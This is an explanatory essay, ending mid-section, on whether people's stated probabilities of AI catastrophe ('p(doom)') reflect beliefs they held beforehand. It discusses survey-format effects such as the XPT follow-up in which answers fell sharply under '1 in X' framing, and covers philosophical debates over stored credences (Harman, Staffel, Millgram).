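# Whether people hold a credence in AI catastrophe before they are asked for one

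## What it means to have a credence before being asked

Researchers, pollsters and journalists regularly ask people how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill or permanently disempower humanity. People usually answer with a number, nicknamed "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% as the figure for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Such a figure is naturally read as a report of how strongly Hinton already believed in the danger, but people can also make up a number on the spot. A passer-by asked what a lorry across the road weighs may well say "twelve tonnes", despite having had no view about the lorry a moment earlier.

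A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim. Philosophers and statisticians usually model it as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *stated probability* is the number a person gives when asked, whether or not they already had a matching credence. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state a probability, from a one-line web form to a months-long forecasting tournament.

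A stated probability can exist without any credence behind it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent a standard survey question about AI risk to 241 language models. Almost 97% of the requests returned a valid answer, and the median was 10%, but Kauk cautions that model outputs are not beliefs. A quick, plausible answer is therefore weak evidence that the respondent held a belief before being asked.

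Whether people held a credence before being asked matters because policy arguments cite people's stated credences, often as an average or a share for a whole group. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% of AI researchers in one survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If many of those researchers formed their attitude during the survey, the group figure measures how people respond to the question rather than what they believed beforehand.

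### An event with no track record

For some unlikely events, a person can check a probability estimate against a record. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of lightning. Researchers know roughly how likely lightning is to kill someone, so they can ask people for that probability in two ways and see which way gets more accurate answers. They can't do this for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened, human extinction could happen only once, and nobody can count how many civilisations like ours built advanced AI and survived. A probability for such an event expresses someone's judgement of the evidence.

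The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions) and 89 experts. Many of the questions concerned 2050 or 2100, too far off for anyone to reward accuracy, so the organisers also asked forecasters to predict each other's forecasts and scored them on that, as Hadshar explains in a summary of the AI results co-written with the Institute. The scores could show who understood the other participants, but nobody yet knows whether they also identify the people who are right about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a field where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. An older definition, on which a credence is the price a person would pay for a bet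 on the claim, doesn't help much either, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction.

A person's state of mind matters more than usual when the estimate is about AI extinction. If someone puts the yearly risk of death by lightning at one in a million, a reader can check mortality records without considering what the speaker believes. There are no such records for AI extinction, so the reader can either examine the speaker's reasons or take the figure as a sign of what the speaker believes. The figure can be such a sign only if the speaker had a belief to report.

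### The outcomes that surveys ask about

"AI catastrophe" is a loose name for several claims, and a person may have a credence in one of them and none in another.

The XPT organisers asked about two outcomes, extinction and catastrophe, each by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Extinction meant that AI would wipe out humanity or cut the world's population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The choice of outcome changes the ranking of risks as well as their size. By Hadshar's figures, the median superforecaster thought a catastrophe by 2100 less likely from AI (2.13%) than from nuclear weapons (4%), but thought extinction more likely from AI (0.38%) than from nuclear weapons (0.074%). So if someone says that AI is "less dangerous than nuclear war", we can't tell from that alone which probability to write down.

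The largest surveys of AI researchers use a third outcome. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked how likely it is that progress in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That outcome includes worlds where billions of people are alive but have permanently lost control of their future. One version of the question had no time limit, another set a limit of 100 years, and a third covered only disasters caused by human inability to control AI systems. Each respondent saw one version.

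Disempowerment and catastrophe can each happen without the other. A plague designed with AI could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge, while AI systems could take over without killing anyone. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader category still, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that people who study such risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that don't involve extinction. Even disempowerment would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), put the chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be one at 95%.

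People's answers also depend on the conditions they are told to assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined almost as in the XPT, is 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard the AI researchers' question, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Most of the gap may come from who chose to attend, but the added assumption also meant that the two groups were answering different questions.

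Public figures often leave out details such as the time horizon when they estimate the risk from AI. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two estimates of the probability of human extinction from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50%, but the statement Klainerman cites gives no time horizon. Marcus Williams reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving and Williams might not disagree, because someone who thought regulation fairly likely could consistently give both estimates.

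### Four states a person might be in

Four people who all type "5%" in the same survey may have been in quite different states of mind when they opened it.

One of them may have had a definite number. Carlsmith is about as clear a case as there is. He broke the argument for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, gave each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

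0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Once Carlsmith had worked out his estimate, he could have recalled it if someone had asked him the next day. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that people generally store their beliefs with numbers attached, but a person can remember a number after working it out. Carlsmith's estimate was still not firm. He calls it "highly-unstable", reports that it moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood, among other things, and raised it to above 10% in May 2022. He published it because he thought a rough number would communicate his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk".

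Another person may have only a phrase, such as "very unlikely" or "less likely than nuclear war", that doesn't specify a number. A comparison gives at most an upper or lower bound, and only if the person has a number for the other event. When this person answers a survey that asks for a probability, someone has to convert the phrase into a number. Kestin and Soares did part of this by pairing words with percentages in their answer options, such as "5–20% (unlikely)" and "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". In an open interview, the speaker has to do it unaided. Karger recalls a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she was optimistic, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said it was not zero but maybe 15%. Karger's point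 is that 15% is very high for a risk that the speaker means to play down. Khan was probably optimistic before the interview, but it is much less clear that she already had the 15% figure in mind.

A person can also be disposed to produce a number without having one in mind. Most people have never considered whether a giraffe would fit in their kitchen, yet it would be odd to say that they had no opinion until someone raised the matter, because what they know about giraffes and kitchens already settles it. A credence in AI catastrophe could be like that. Someone who has followed the subject for years without putting a figure on it might still reliably rank the danger above asteroids and below pandemics, and give an answer near 5% to any sensible form of the question. On some accounts of belief, this person had a credence of about 5% all along. But almost everybody is disposed to produce *some*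 number when a form requires one, and so are Kauk's language models. To count as a credence, the disposition has to amount to more than a readiness to give a number when asked.

Finally, a person may have had no number or leaning before being asked, and perhaps had never thought about the matter. Philosophers call the lack of any degree of belief in a claim, even a vague one, a credal gap. If this person answers 5%, the answer is what psychologists call a *constructed judgment*, one that a person puts together when asked, from whatever comes to mind and whatever the question supplies. Experts may be in this position too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A researcher may work on neural networks for years without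 ever considering how likely they are to cause human extinction.

Some surveys ask people how confident they are in their answers, which might help to sort these cases, but being confident in an answer is different from having held it before being asked. Kestin and Soares used a five-point confidence scale that started at "Not at all confident (pure guess)", and the average before the talk was 2.72. Carlsmith had a number but little confidence in it, and a person with no earlier opinion can feel quite sure of an answer they thought of seconds ago.

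### Percentages, chances and log odds

Small probabilities are hard to tell apart as percentages. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, which most readers will find easier to grasp as 1 in a million. Both forms state a chance. People often call a chance "odds", and the Forecasting Research Institute itself writes of "50% odds", but strictly, odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not. A chance of 1 in 50 means odds of 1 to 49.

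The *log odds* of a probability p are the logarithm of those odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With p = 0.02, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204, and their base-10 logarithm is −1.69. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and any lower probability has negative log odds. For small probabilities, lowering the log odds by 1 makes the event about ten times less likely, a difference called an order of magnitude.

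| Percentage | Chance | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 50 | −1.69 |
| 0.00033% | 1 in 300,000 | −5.48 |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | −7.48 |

The two lower rows are nearly equal in percentage points, both about two points below the top row, but their odds differ by a factor of 100, which is two full steps in log odds. All three would fall into the lowest answer box at the Harvard event. An answer of exactly 0% can't be placed on the log scale, because its log odds are minus infinity. According to Kauk's analysis, at least one in twenty of the AI researchers gave that answer, though they seem more likely to have meant "too small to bother with" than to have claimed absolute certainty.

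People probably don't have such distinctions in mind before a survey. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger says that people who give low probabilities "often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000". The top and bottom rows of the table both show the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 that members of the public gave the Institute. The top row comes from a plain question, and the bottom row from a question asked after respondents had seen the known probabilities of some other rare events.

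## Ask again in another format

If a person has a credence before being asked for it, they should give roughly the same number when asked about the same event in two answer formats. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a test close to this on members of the public, as a side project to the XPT, and the two sets of answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

### The public survey and its follow-up

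To compare the tournament's participants with ordinary people, the Institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions about existential risk. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalls wondering at first whether the Institute had learned anything from its experts that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

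The Institute then went back to people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). An event that researchers show for comparison is a *reference risk*, even if it isn't dangerous. Respondents then had to replace the X in "1 in X" with their own number.

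| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Some retellings compare the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, although the first figure is for all causes and the second is for AI. This makes the fall look twice as large as it was.

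A given person's chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000. A 2% chance is 6,000 times that, and a chance of 1 in 30 million is a hundredth of it. No single credence fits both answers. The list of reference risks contained no information about AI, so it gave respondents no reason to change their minds about the danger itself. At least one of the two medians, and perhaps both, therefore misdescribes what these people believed before the survey.

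The ratio between the two estimates hardly changed. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in "1 in X". A ratio of medians is a rough measure, and anyone who sees that AI is only one possible cause will give it the lower number. Still, these are the answers one would expect from people who have some sense of how the two risks compare but very little sense of how large either is.

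### Separating the format from the reference risks

The Institute's follow-up used a new answer format and also had people read a list of reference risks first. Because it made both changes at once, we can't tell from the result which one affected the answers. Other researchers have made these changes one at a time, but mostly when asking about more familiar dangers.

The "1 in X" format seems to make a given chance feel bigger. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, researchers showed people the same probability in several forms and measured how risky it seemed. Compared with a percentage, "x in 100" raised perceived risk by 11 percentage points and "1 in x" raised it by 30. If "1 in 1,000" feels more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express only mild worry has to choose a larger X, so the format alone should lower the probabilities people give. The XPT result is in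 that direction, but the effect is probably too small to account for its size. The smallest chance in the COVID-19 study's comparison was 0.1%, and the researchers saw hints that the difference between formats was shrinking there.

A study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, comes closer to the XPT because people had to supply the probabilities themselves. Some gave the percentage chance of an avalanche on a slope, and others said how many slopes or days out of 100 would have one. Nobody saw reference risks. The frequency format produced lower average answers in some cases, perhaps because people pictured an avalanche first and then thought of the hundred slopes where it could happen. However, respondents answered on a slider that moved in whole numbers, so they couldn't give an answer like 1 in a million.

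The most direct evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015). A risk ladder is a list of hazards in order of probability, much like the list the Institute used. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without comparison risks in view. The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing the comparison risks did not reduce this effect. The comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less.

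Both of the Institute's changes therefore probably mattered, although this evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to the 600,000-fold fall. The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a list of reference risks helps people express a belief they already have. If it did, people's numbers should agree better with their own ratings on other scales after they see the list, but the researchers found no such improvement.

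### The answers on offer

The results of earlier surveys about human extinction, most of which didn't mention AI, depended heavily on the answers respondents could give. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a report on an online survey of 395 Americans in 2018, compares several of these earlier surveys.

In 2013 Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries. The lowest answer on their list was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". A respondent who thought that extinction within a century had a one-in-a-million chance could only tick 1 in 100, and would appear in the data as believing in a 1% risk. 24% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed a percentage into a blank box.

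A blank box sets no lower limit, but people may still not enter fractions of a percent. In 2018, 34% of respondents asked about extinction within 50 years typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between. Most seem to have been thinking in whole percentage points. The XPT's graduates were more willing to go lower, giving a median of 0.001% for AI extinction by 2030. That makes it harder to dismiss their 2% for 2100 as the smallest answer they thought the question allowed.

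The median can vary greatly even when the question stays the same. In 2017 the mathematician Spencer Greenberg asked online samples about extinction within 50 years and offered eighteen answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people read the same wording, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. (The 2018 report also gives the lower figure as 0.0001%, so the gap is a factor of either 100,000 or 10,000.) The averages across Greenberg's studies, however, stayed between 11% and 18%.

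Medians can jump like this when answers fall into two clumps. Suppose 49 out of 100 people choose a number close to zero and 51 choose 1% or more. The median is then at least 1%. If two of the 51 switch to a number close to zero, the median also drops close to zero, although the other 98 people haven't changed their answers.

The same thing may have inflated the XPT result. Some respondents must have lowered their answers enormously, because half of them ended up at or below 1 in 30 million for AI. The median fell 600,000-fold, but the typical respondent's answer didn't necessarily fall by that much. Comparing each respondent's two answers would show how many people changed their answers, and by how much.

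Surveys that report percentages agree closely. The XPT's graduates put extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the 2018 respondents gave the same median for the next 100 years. Participants in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a set of five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, also put extinction this century at 5%. The public may already believe the risk is 5%, but people would also give similar numbers if they shared only a vague feeling that extinction is unlikely and turned feelings into percentages in similar ways. We can't tell which is true from surveys that all use the same format.

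### Four explanations and a question without numbers

The Institute later gave the public a list without the lowest reference risks, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger says these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

There are at least four explanations for why answers shift so much, and they differ on what people had in mind before the survey. Asking a question that doesn't involve numbers could help tell them apart. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris and the Institute, 2023) describes a plan to ask forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as the risk of a lightning strike. Lightning kills somebody every year, so the question would have to refer to the chance that one particular person will die from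 it.

**No prior attitude.** Most respondents may have had no view about extinction from AI and made up an answer each time, using cues in the question. A percentage question suggests a number between 0 and 100, while a list of rare events suggests odds of one in thousands or millions. If respondents had no view, they would also make up their comparisons, so their answers should depend on incidental details, such as whether the previous question was about asteroids or coin flips. Some should also contradict themselves, for example by ranking AI above lightning, lightning above nuclear war, and nuclear war above AI.

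The 2018 survey offers some support for this explanation. Of the 395 respondents, 49 wrote, unprompted, that they rarely or never think about human extinction. But respondents were fairly sure of their answers. On a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"), median confidence was 65 for the 100-year question, and 100 was the most common answer. The survey's author had expected much lower figures, and took the high confidence as some evidence against the idea that people were choosing numbers arbitrarily.

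A reader of the 2018 report suggested another explanation for that confidence. Someone may be quite sure that extinction is very unlikely, type "1%" because it feels like the bottom of the scale, and then report high confidence. They are confident about "very unlikely", and the 1% is just their way of writing it down. Given a list of odds that runs into the millions, the same person would write a much smaller number without having changed their mind.

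On this account, people should be consistent when they compare AI extinction with everyday events, such as rolling a six, because "very unlikely" is enough to tell them which is less likely. They should be much less consistent when they compare it with a lightning strike, because a belief no finer than "very unlikely" gives them no way to rank two very unlikely events.

Lina Khan's "optimistic" estimate of 15% shows how poorly a verbal description of a risk can match the number. A 15% chance is only slightly smaller than the chance of rolling a six, and few people would feel optimistic about a game in which a six kills everyone. Khan may have been using other people's p(doom) figures as reference risks, such as the 50% quoted for Hinton, and 15% is low by comparison.

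Something similar may be true of the 5% estimate in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Participants said the chance of extinction would have to reach about 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. They may firmly believe that the actual chance is well below that level without being sure of either number. If researchers asked both questions again as "1 in X", both numbers might be much smaller but in the same order.

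Respondents may have had a fairly definite degree of belief all along but not known how to express it as a number until they saw examples of small probabilities in the reference risks. In that case the 2% was a mistake and the 1 in 30 million was a better report of the same belief. Karger leans partly towards this view and expects reference risks to improve people's forecasts of unlikely events, but stresses that nobody knows yet whether they do.

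An example from the interview shows how a reference risk can help. Karger asked Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that a given person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that few people die from lightning nowadays and that allergies to stings are probably a bit more common, so the answer might be 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, it is around 1 in 50,000.

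Rodriguez's estimate went well past the figure for lightning rather than simply drifting towards it. Rodriguez could use the lightning risk as a fixed point and judge the distance from it using existing knowledge of allergies. It is less obvious what a member of the public could use to decide that AI extinction is three times less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

If people were only learning the scale, they should rank AI extinction well below death by lightning even before they see any figures, provided they know roughly how rare lightning deaths are. They should also type something like 0.000003% when asked for a percentage a month later, rather than go back to 2%.

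**Anchoring** is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. A list with lightning at 1 in 300,000 and the presidency at 1 in 10 million could pull answers down, and a percentage question could keep them up by making people think of numbers from 1 to 99. Asking people to compare likelihoods without showing them figures would remove these anchors. If anchoring alone explained the difference between formats, changing the figures on the list would change people's "1 in X" answers but not their comparisons. Anchoring doesn't by itself predict which way those comparisons would go, because it can affect people whether or not they already had an opinion.

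The shortened list helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. A person who had learned the scale and settled on 1 in 30 million should stick to roughly that figure when the lowest options are removed. The people who moved to the new lowest number evidently hadn't settled on anything like it. Ordinary anchoring doesn't quite fit them either, since they saw several numbers and chose the smallest. They behaved most like people who wanted to say "as unlikely as you'll let me". But Karger mentions only "several" such respondents, and a different explanation may fit others in the sample.

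Asking the question may also change the belief. Morris points out that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once prompted to think about the possibility. If that happened here, a respondent who had always ignored AI extinction might sincerely believe the risk was 2%, but only during the survey. Comparisons wouldn't avoid this problem, because they also bring the danger to mind.

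### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers?

Policy arguments rely much more on experts' estimates than on the public's, and those estimates are nearly always percentages. Soon after the XPT report appeared in 2023, a critic and an employee of the Institute discussed online whether the experts' numbers would collapse in the same way.

The critic thought the public survey was very strong evidence of anchoring and wondered whether high expert estimates of AI risk were only a product of it. The employee, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's own participants. In the employee's opinion, most of the experts already had considered views, and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities than the public is. The critic agreed that the effect would shrink, most of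 all for superforecasters, but answered that it would have to shrink a lot before it stopped mattering. If the new format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, their medians for AI extinction by 2100 would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, which is close to a given person's chance of being killed by lightning.

Some evidence supports the employee's side. The superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 shows that many of them are comfortable with tiny percentages. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either the experts or the superforecasters, which would be odd if they had no settled views. But people can have settled views on the arguments without having settled on a number. Someone can be firmly worried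 about AI and still have no good reason to write 3% instead of 0.3%.

We can't settle the matter from their forecasting records either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both groups beat the public. But success on such short-term questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating one-in-a-million chances.

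When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in September 2024, the Institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. Testing it on experts would not be hard, because the organisers of the big survey of AI researchers already assign some answer formats at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Some respondents give the probability that something will happen by a fixed year, and others give the year by which it will reach a fixed probability. Randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or as "1 in X" would show how far the researchers' median of 5% depends on being asked for a percentage.

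A fuller design would also separate the effect of the format from that of the reference risks. People in the 2023 discussion suggested giving some respondents the same rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and giving others the "1 in X" format with only moderately unlikely examples, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident. If answers stayed high in the second group, the rare events on the Institute's list would be the likely cause of the fall, but if they dropped anyway, the format would be the more likely cause.

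Morris says the Institute's plans include testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. The results would matter for policy because some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger and be far more careful. Commenting on the plans, Stan Pinsent thought people were much more likely to overstate a chance as small as 0.000001% than to understate a bigger one, because they rarely think about anything so unlikely.

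Pinsent also proposed asking in two stages. Respondents would first pick a step on a scale where each step represents a probability ten times lower than the one before, and then narrow down their answer within that step. One advantage is that they wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. But the scale must have a lowest step, and the people who chose the lowest number on the Institute's shortened list might well choose that step too.

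Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Institute, has led a large experiment on how best to ask about unlikely events, using events whose frequencies are known. Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking were proving more accurate than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the finding might not last. If it does, survey designers will have a good reason to prefer one format over another, but they still won't know whether respondents held a credence beforehand, because a format can improve accuracy by helping people work out a new answer, as Rodriguez did with bee stings.

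## Look for a number recorded in the mind

Whether someone held a credence before a survey depends partly on what it means to hold one. On the strictest standard, a person has a credence of 5% in AI catastrophe only if their mind stores that figure, much as it stores their phone number. A degree of belief stored this way is an *explicit credence*.

In a 1986 book about how people revise their views, Gilbert Harman argued that people have very few credences stored in the mind as numbers, and that they couldn't manage the numbers if they had more. A chapter of the book appeared again as *Change in view* (2008).

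### Harman's argument

According to Harman, a person believes a claim explicitly if their mind contains a representation of it, and implicitly if it doesn't but they could easily infer the claim from things they explicitly believe. His example of an implicit belief is that 104 + 3 = 107, which hardly anyone has memorised but anyone who can add can work out at once. Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, gives the example of someone with two siblings, who also believes that they don't have 12,546 siblings but doesn't need a separate record of it. Explicit beliefs don't have to be conscious, since people still know their phone numbers when thinking about something else.

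In *Change in view*, Harman treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing, because the representation is either in memory or not. He accepts that people are surer of some things than of others, but denies that they usually keep a number for how sure they are. On his account, implicit beliefs vary in strength because some inferences are quicker and more automatic than others. An explicit belief is strong if it would be hard to give up, perhaps because the person would have to change many other beliefs too. For example, someone who stopped believing that Paris is in France would have to revise far more than someone who stopped believing that the corner café closes at six.

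Harman also argued that people couldn't reason with numerical credences even if they had them. The standard rule for revising credences is called conditionalization. When a person learns some evidence E, their new credence in a claim A should equal the credence they already had in A given E:

new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) / old credence in E

Harman took this to mean that people would need credences ready for anything they might learn. Ten possible pieces of evidence, each either true or false, can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. A person would need a number for each combination, for every claim they might want to revise. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, says there would be too many propositions for one person's mind to represent.

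According to Feldman, Harman found it hard to say whether the theory described how people reason or how they ought to reason. For judging a survey answer, it matters only whether people do keep numbers in their heads, not whether they should.

### Strong beliefs and stubborn beliefs

Staffel raises an objection, taken from the philosopher Keith Frankish, to Harman's explanation of why some beliefs are stronger than others. Before a race between five horses, a spectator might give one of them, Darwin's Pride, a 50% chance of winning. The spectator believes neither that the horse will win nor that it won't, so there is no belief whose stubbornness could explain the 50%. Harman's explanation fails in the same way for the 50% chance of AI catastrophe that people attribute to Hinton. It works better for someone who says 5%, because that person presumably believes the catastrophe won't happen and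 could hold that belief more or less stubbornly.

Even then, the strongest belief may not be the hardest to give up. Staffel imagines a big jar of red and black marbles in unknown proportions. One person has drawn 20 marbles, 19 of them black, and is 95% confident that a particular later draw will be black. Another has drawn a million, 900,000 of them black, and is 90% confident. If each then draws 20 reds in a row, the share of black among the marbles drawn falls to 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, for the first person, but stays just below 90% for the second. The first person therefore has much more reason to lower their confidence, even though they started out more confident.

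Estimates of AI risk, such as Carlsmith's, can be as easy to shift as the first person's. So we can't infer the size of a person's credence from how firmly they hold their views, although Harman's account suggests we can. But this doesn't show that anyone stores credences as numbers. Staffel uses numbers to model how confident people are, without claiming that the numbers are present in anyone's mind.

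### A billion numbers or 240

In Harman's counting problem, the number of probabilities a person would have to store roughly doubles with each added claim. A full joint distribution gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no claims. Suppose 30 such claims bear on AI catastrophe, such as whether governments will sign a treaty or whether AI systems will design their successors. There are 2^30 combinations, and the last probability follows from the rest because they must add up to 1, so the person would need 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers. Memorising one every second without a break would take about 34 years.

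The count assumes that any claim might bear directly on any other. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that most beliefs don't bear on each other directly. Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on those about East Asian politics only because the store sells newspapers. Once Millgram has settled how likely it is that a newspaper sold there is a real copy of *The New York Times*, nothing else about the store matters to the political beliefs.

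A Bayesian network makes use of this. It links each claim only to the claims it directly depends on, and gives it a small table with one probability for each combination of answers to those claims. If a claim depends directly on three others, its table has 2^3 = 8 entries. Thirty claims with at most three such links each therefore need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. (The exact maximum is 223, because the first few claims in the network have fewer than three others to depend on.)

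| Yes-or-no claims | Full joint distribution | Network, at most three links each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | up to 80 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | up to 160 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | up to 240 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | up to 320 |

Carlsmith's calculation took a similar shortcut. A full joint distribution over six premises needs 63 numbers, but Carlsmith wanted only the probability that all six were true, so he needed just one credence for each premise, given that the earlier ones were true.

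This defeats the claim that nobody could store enough probabilities, at least when beliefs are loosely connected. Millgram grants that Harman would be right about a person whose beliefs all bore directly on one another. Beliefs about AI may be closer to that than beliefs about grocery stores, since the speed of progress, competition between countries, regulation and the success of safety research all affect each other. And a person who could store 240 probabilities doesn't necessarily store any, as Carlsmith had to work out the six he used.

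*Giving up certainties* answers Harman's count with a single rule that takes even less memory. It gives every combination of claims the same probability. With 30 claims, each combination gets about one in a billion, so a mind can have a billion probabilities without storing a billion records. But nobody could learn from experience with this rule, because it gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, and learning about one claim doesn't change the probability of the others. If AI catastrophe were one of the 30 claims, someone who followed the rule would put it at 50% whatever they learned about the other 29.

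The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater suggest that a mind may not need to store probabilities. It could draw samples from a rough model of how the world works, by imagining some of the ways things could go. Someone who wants to know the chance of rain at a June wedding might recall a few June afternoons and see how many were wet. This avoids Harman's storage problem, but it supports his view that people seldom have a number recorded, because the person already has a model of June weather but forms a probability only by using it.

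### Making up credences as evidence arrives

Staffel replies that people can reason with degrees of belief without preparing for every possible piece of evidence. Suppose someone gives four horses these chances of winning a race: Aristotle 0.4, Bacon 0.3, Confucius 0.15 and Descartes 0.15. If they then learn that Aristotle will definitely lose, they can work out Bacon's new chance on the spot, as 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, without having stored that number beforehand.

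Sometimes the old credences don't determine the new one. In another of Staffel's examples, a Formula 1 fan is 80% confident that Jenson Button will finish second, but drops to 5% on hearing that Button must slow down to save fuel. The fan almost certainly had no earlier credence about Button finishing second given a fuel shortage with that many laps left, but knows enough about racing to form one. Staffel adds that people may use shortcuts instead of the full rule, and that fast, automatic thinking can handle far more information than a person can consciously track.

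Everyday planning seems to involve degrees of belief too. Staffel describes Waltraud, who is choosing between Friday and Saturday for a party and knows that each of three friends is free on only one of those days. Waltraud is 70% confident that Franz is free on Saturday, 70% confident that Kunz is free on Friday and 60% confident that Hinz is free on Saturday. Franz and Kunz cancel out, so Waltraud chooses Saturday because of Hinz. (The expected number of guests is 1.6 on Saturday and 1.4 on Friday.) If Waltraud had simply believed that Franz and Hinz were free on Saturday, choosing that day would clearly have been reasoning, and Staffel sees no good reason to treat the choice based on degrees of belief differently.

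Staffel also cites two sets of experiments. Parsons and Osherson (2001) recorded people's brain activity during two tasks. In one, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from some premises, and in the other, whether the premises made it very likely. The patterns of activity differed, which is some evidence that people handle likelihood differently from logic. This doesn't show that the brain keeps a number for each belief, and the tasks didn't involve numbers. Zhao and colleagues (2009) found that people could readily estimate conditional probabilities for unfamiliar events, which Staffel takes as a sign that people can generate credences when they need them.

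Zhao's result suggests that people can reason with probabilities they never stored, which supports Staffel against Harman. But it is also another reason not to take a fluent survey answer as a sign of an earlier belief.

### Beliefs about probabilities

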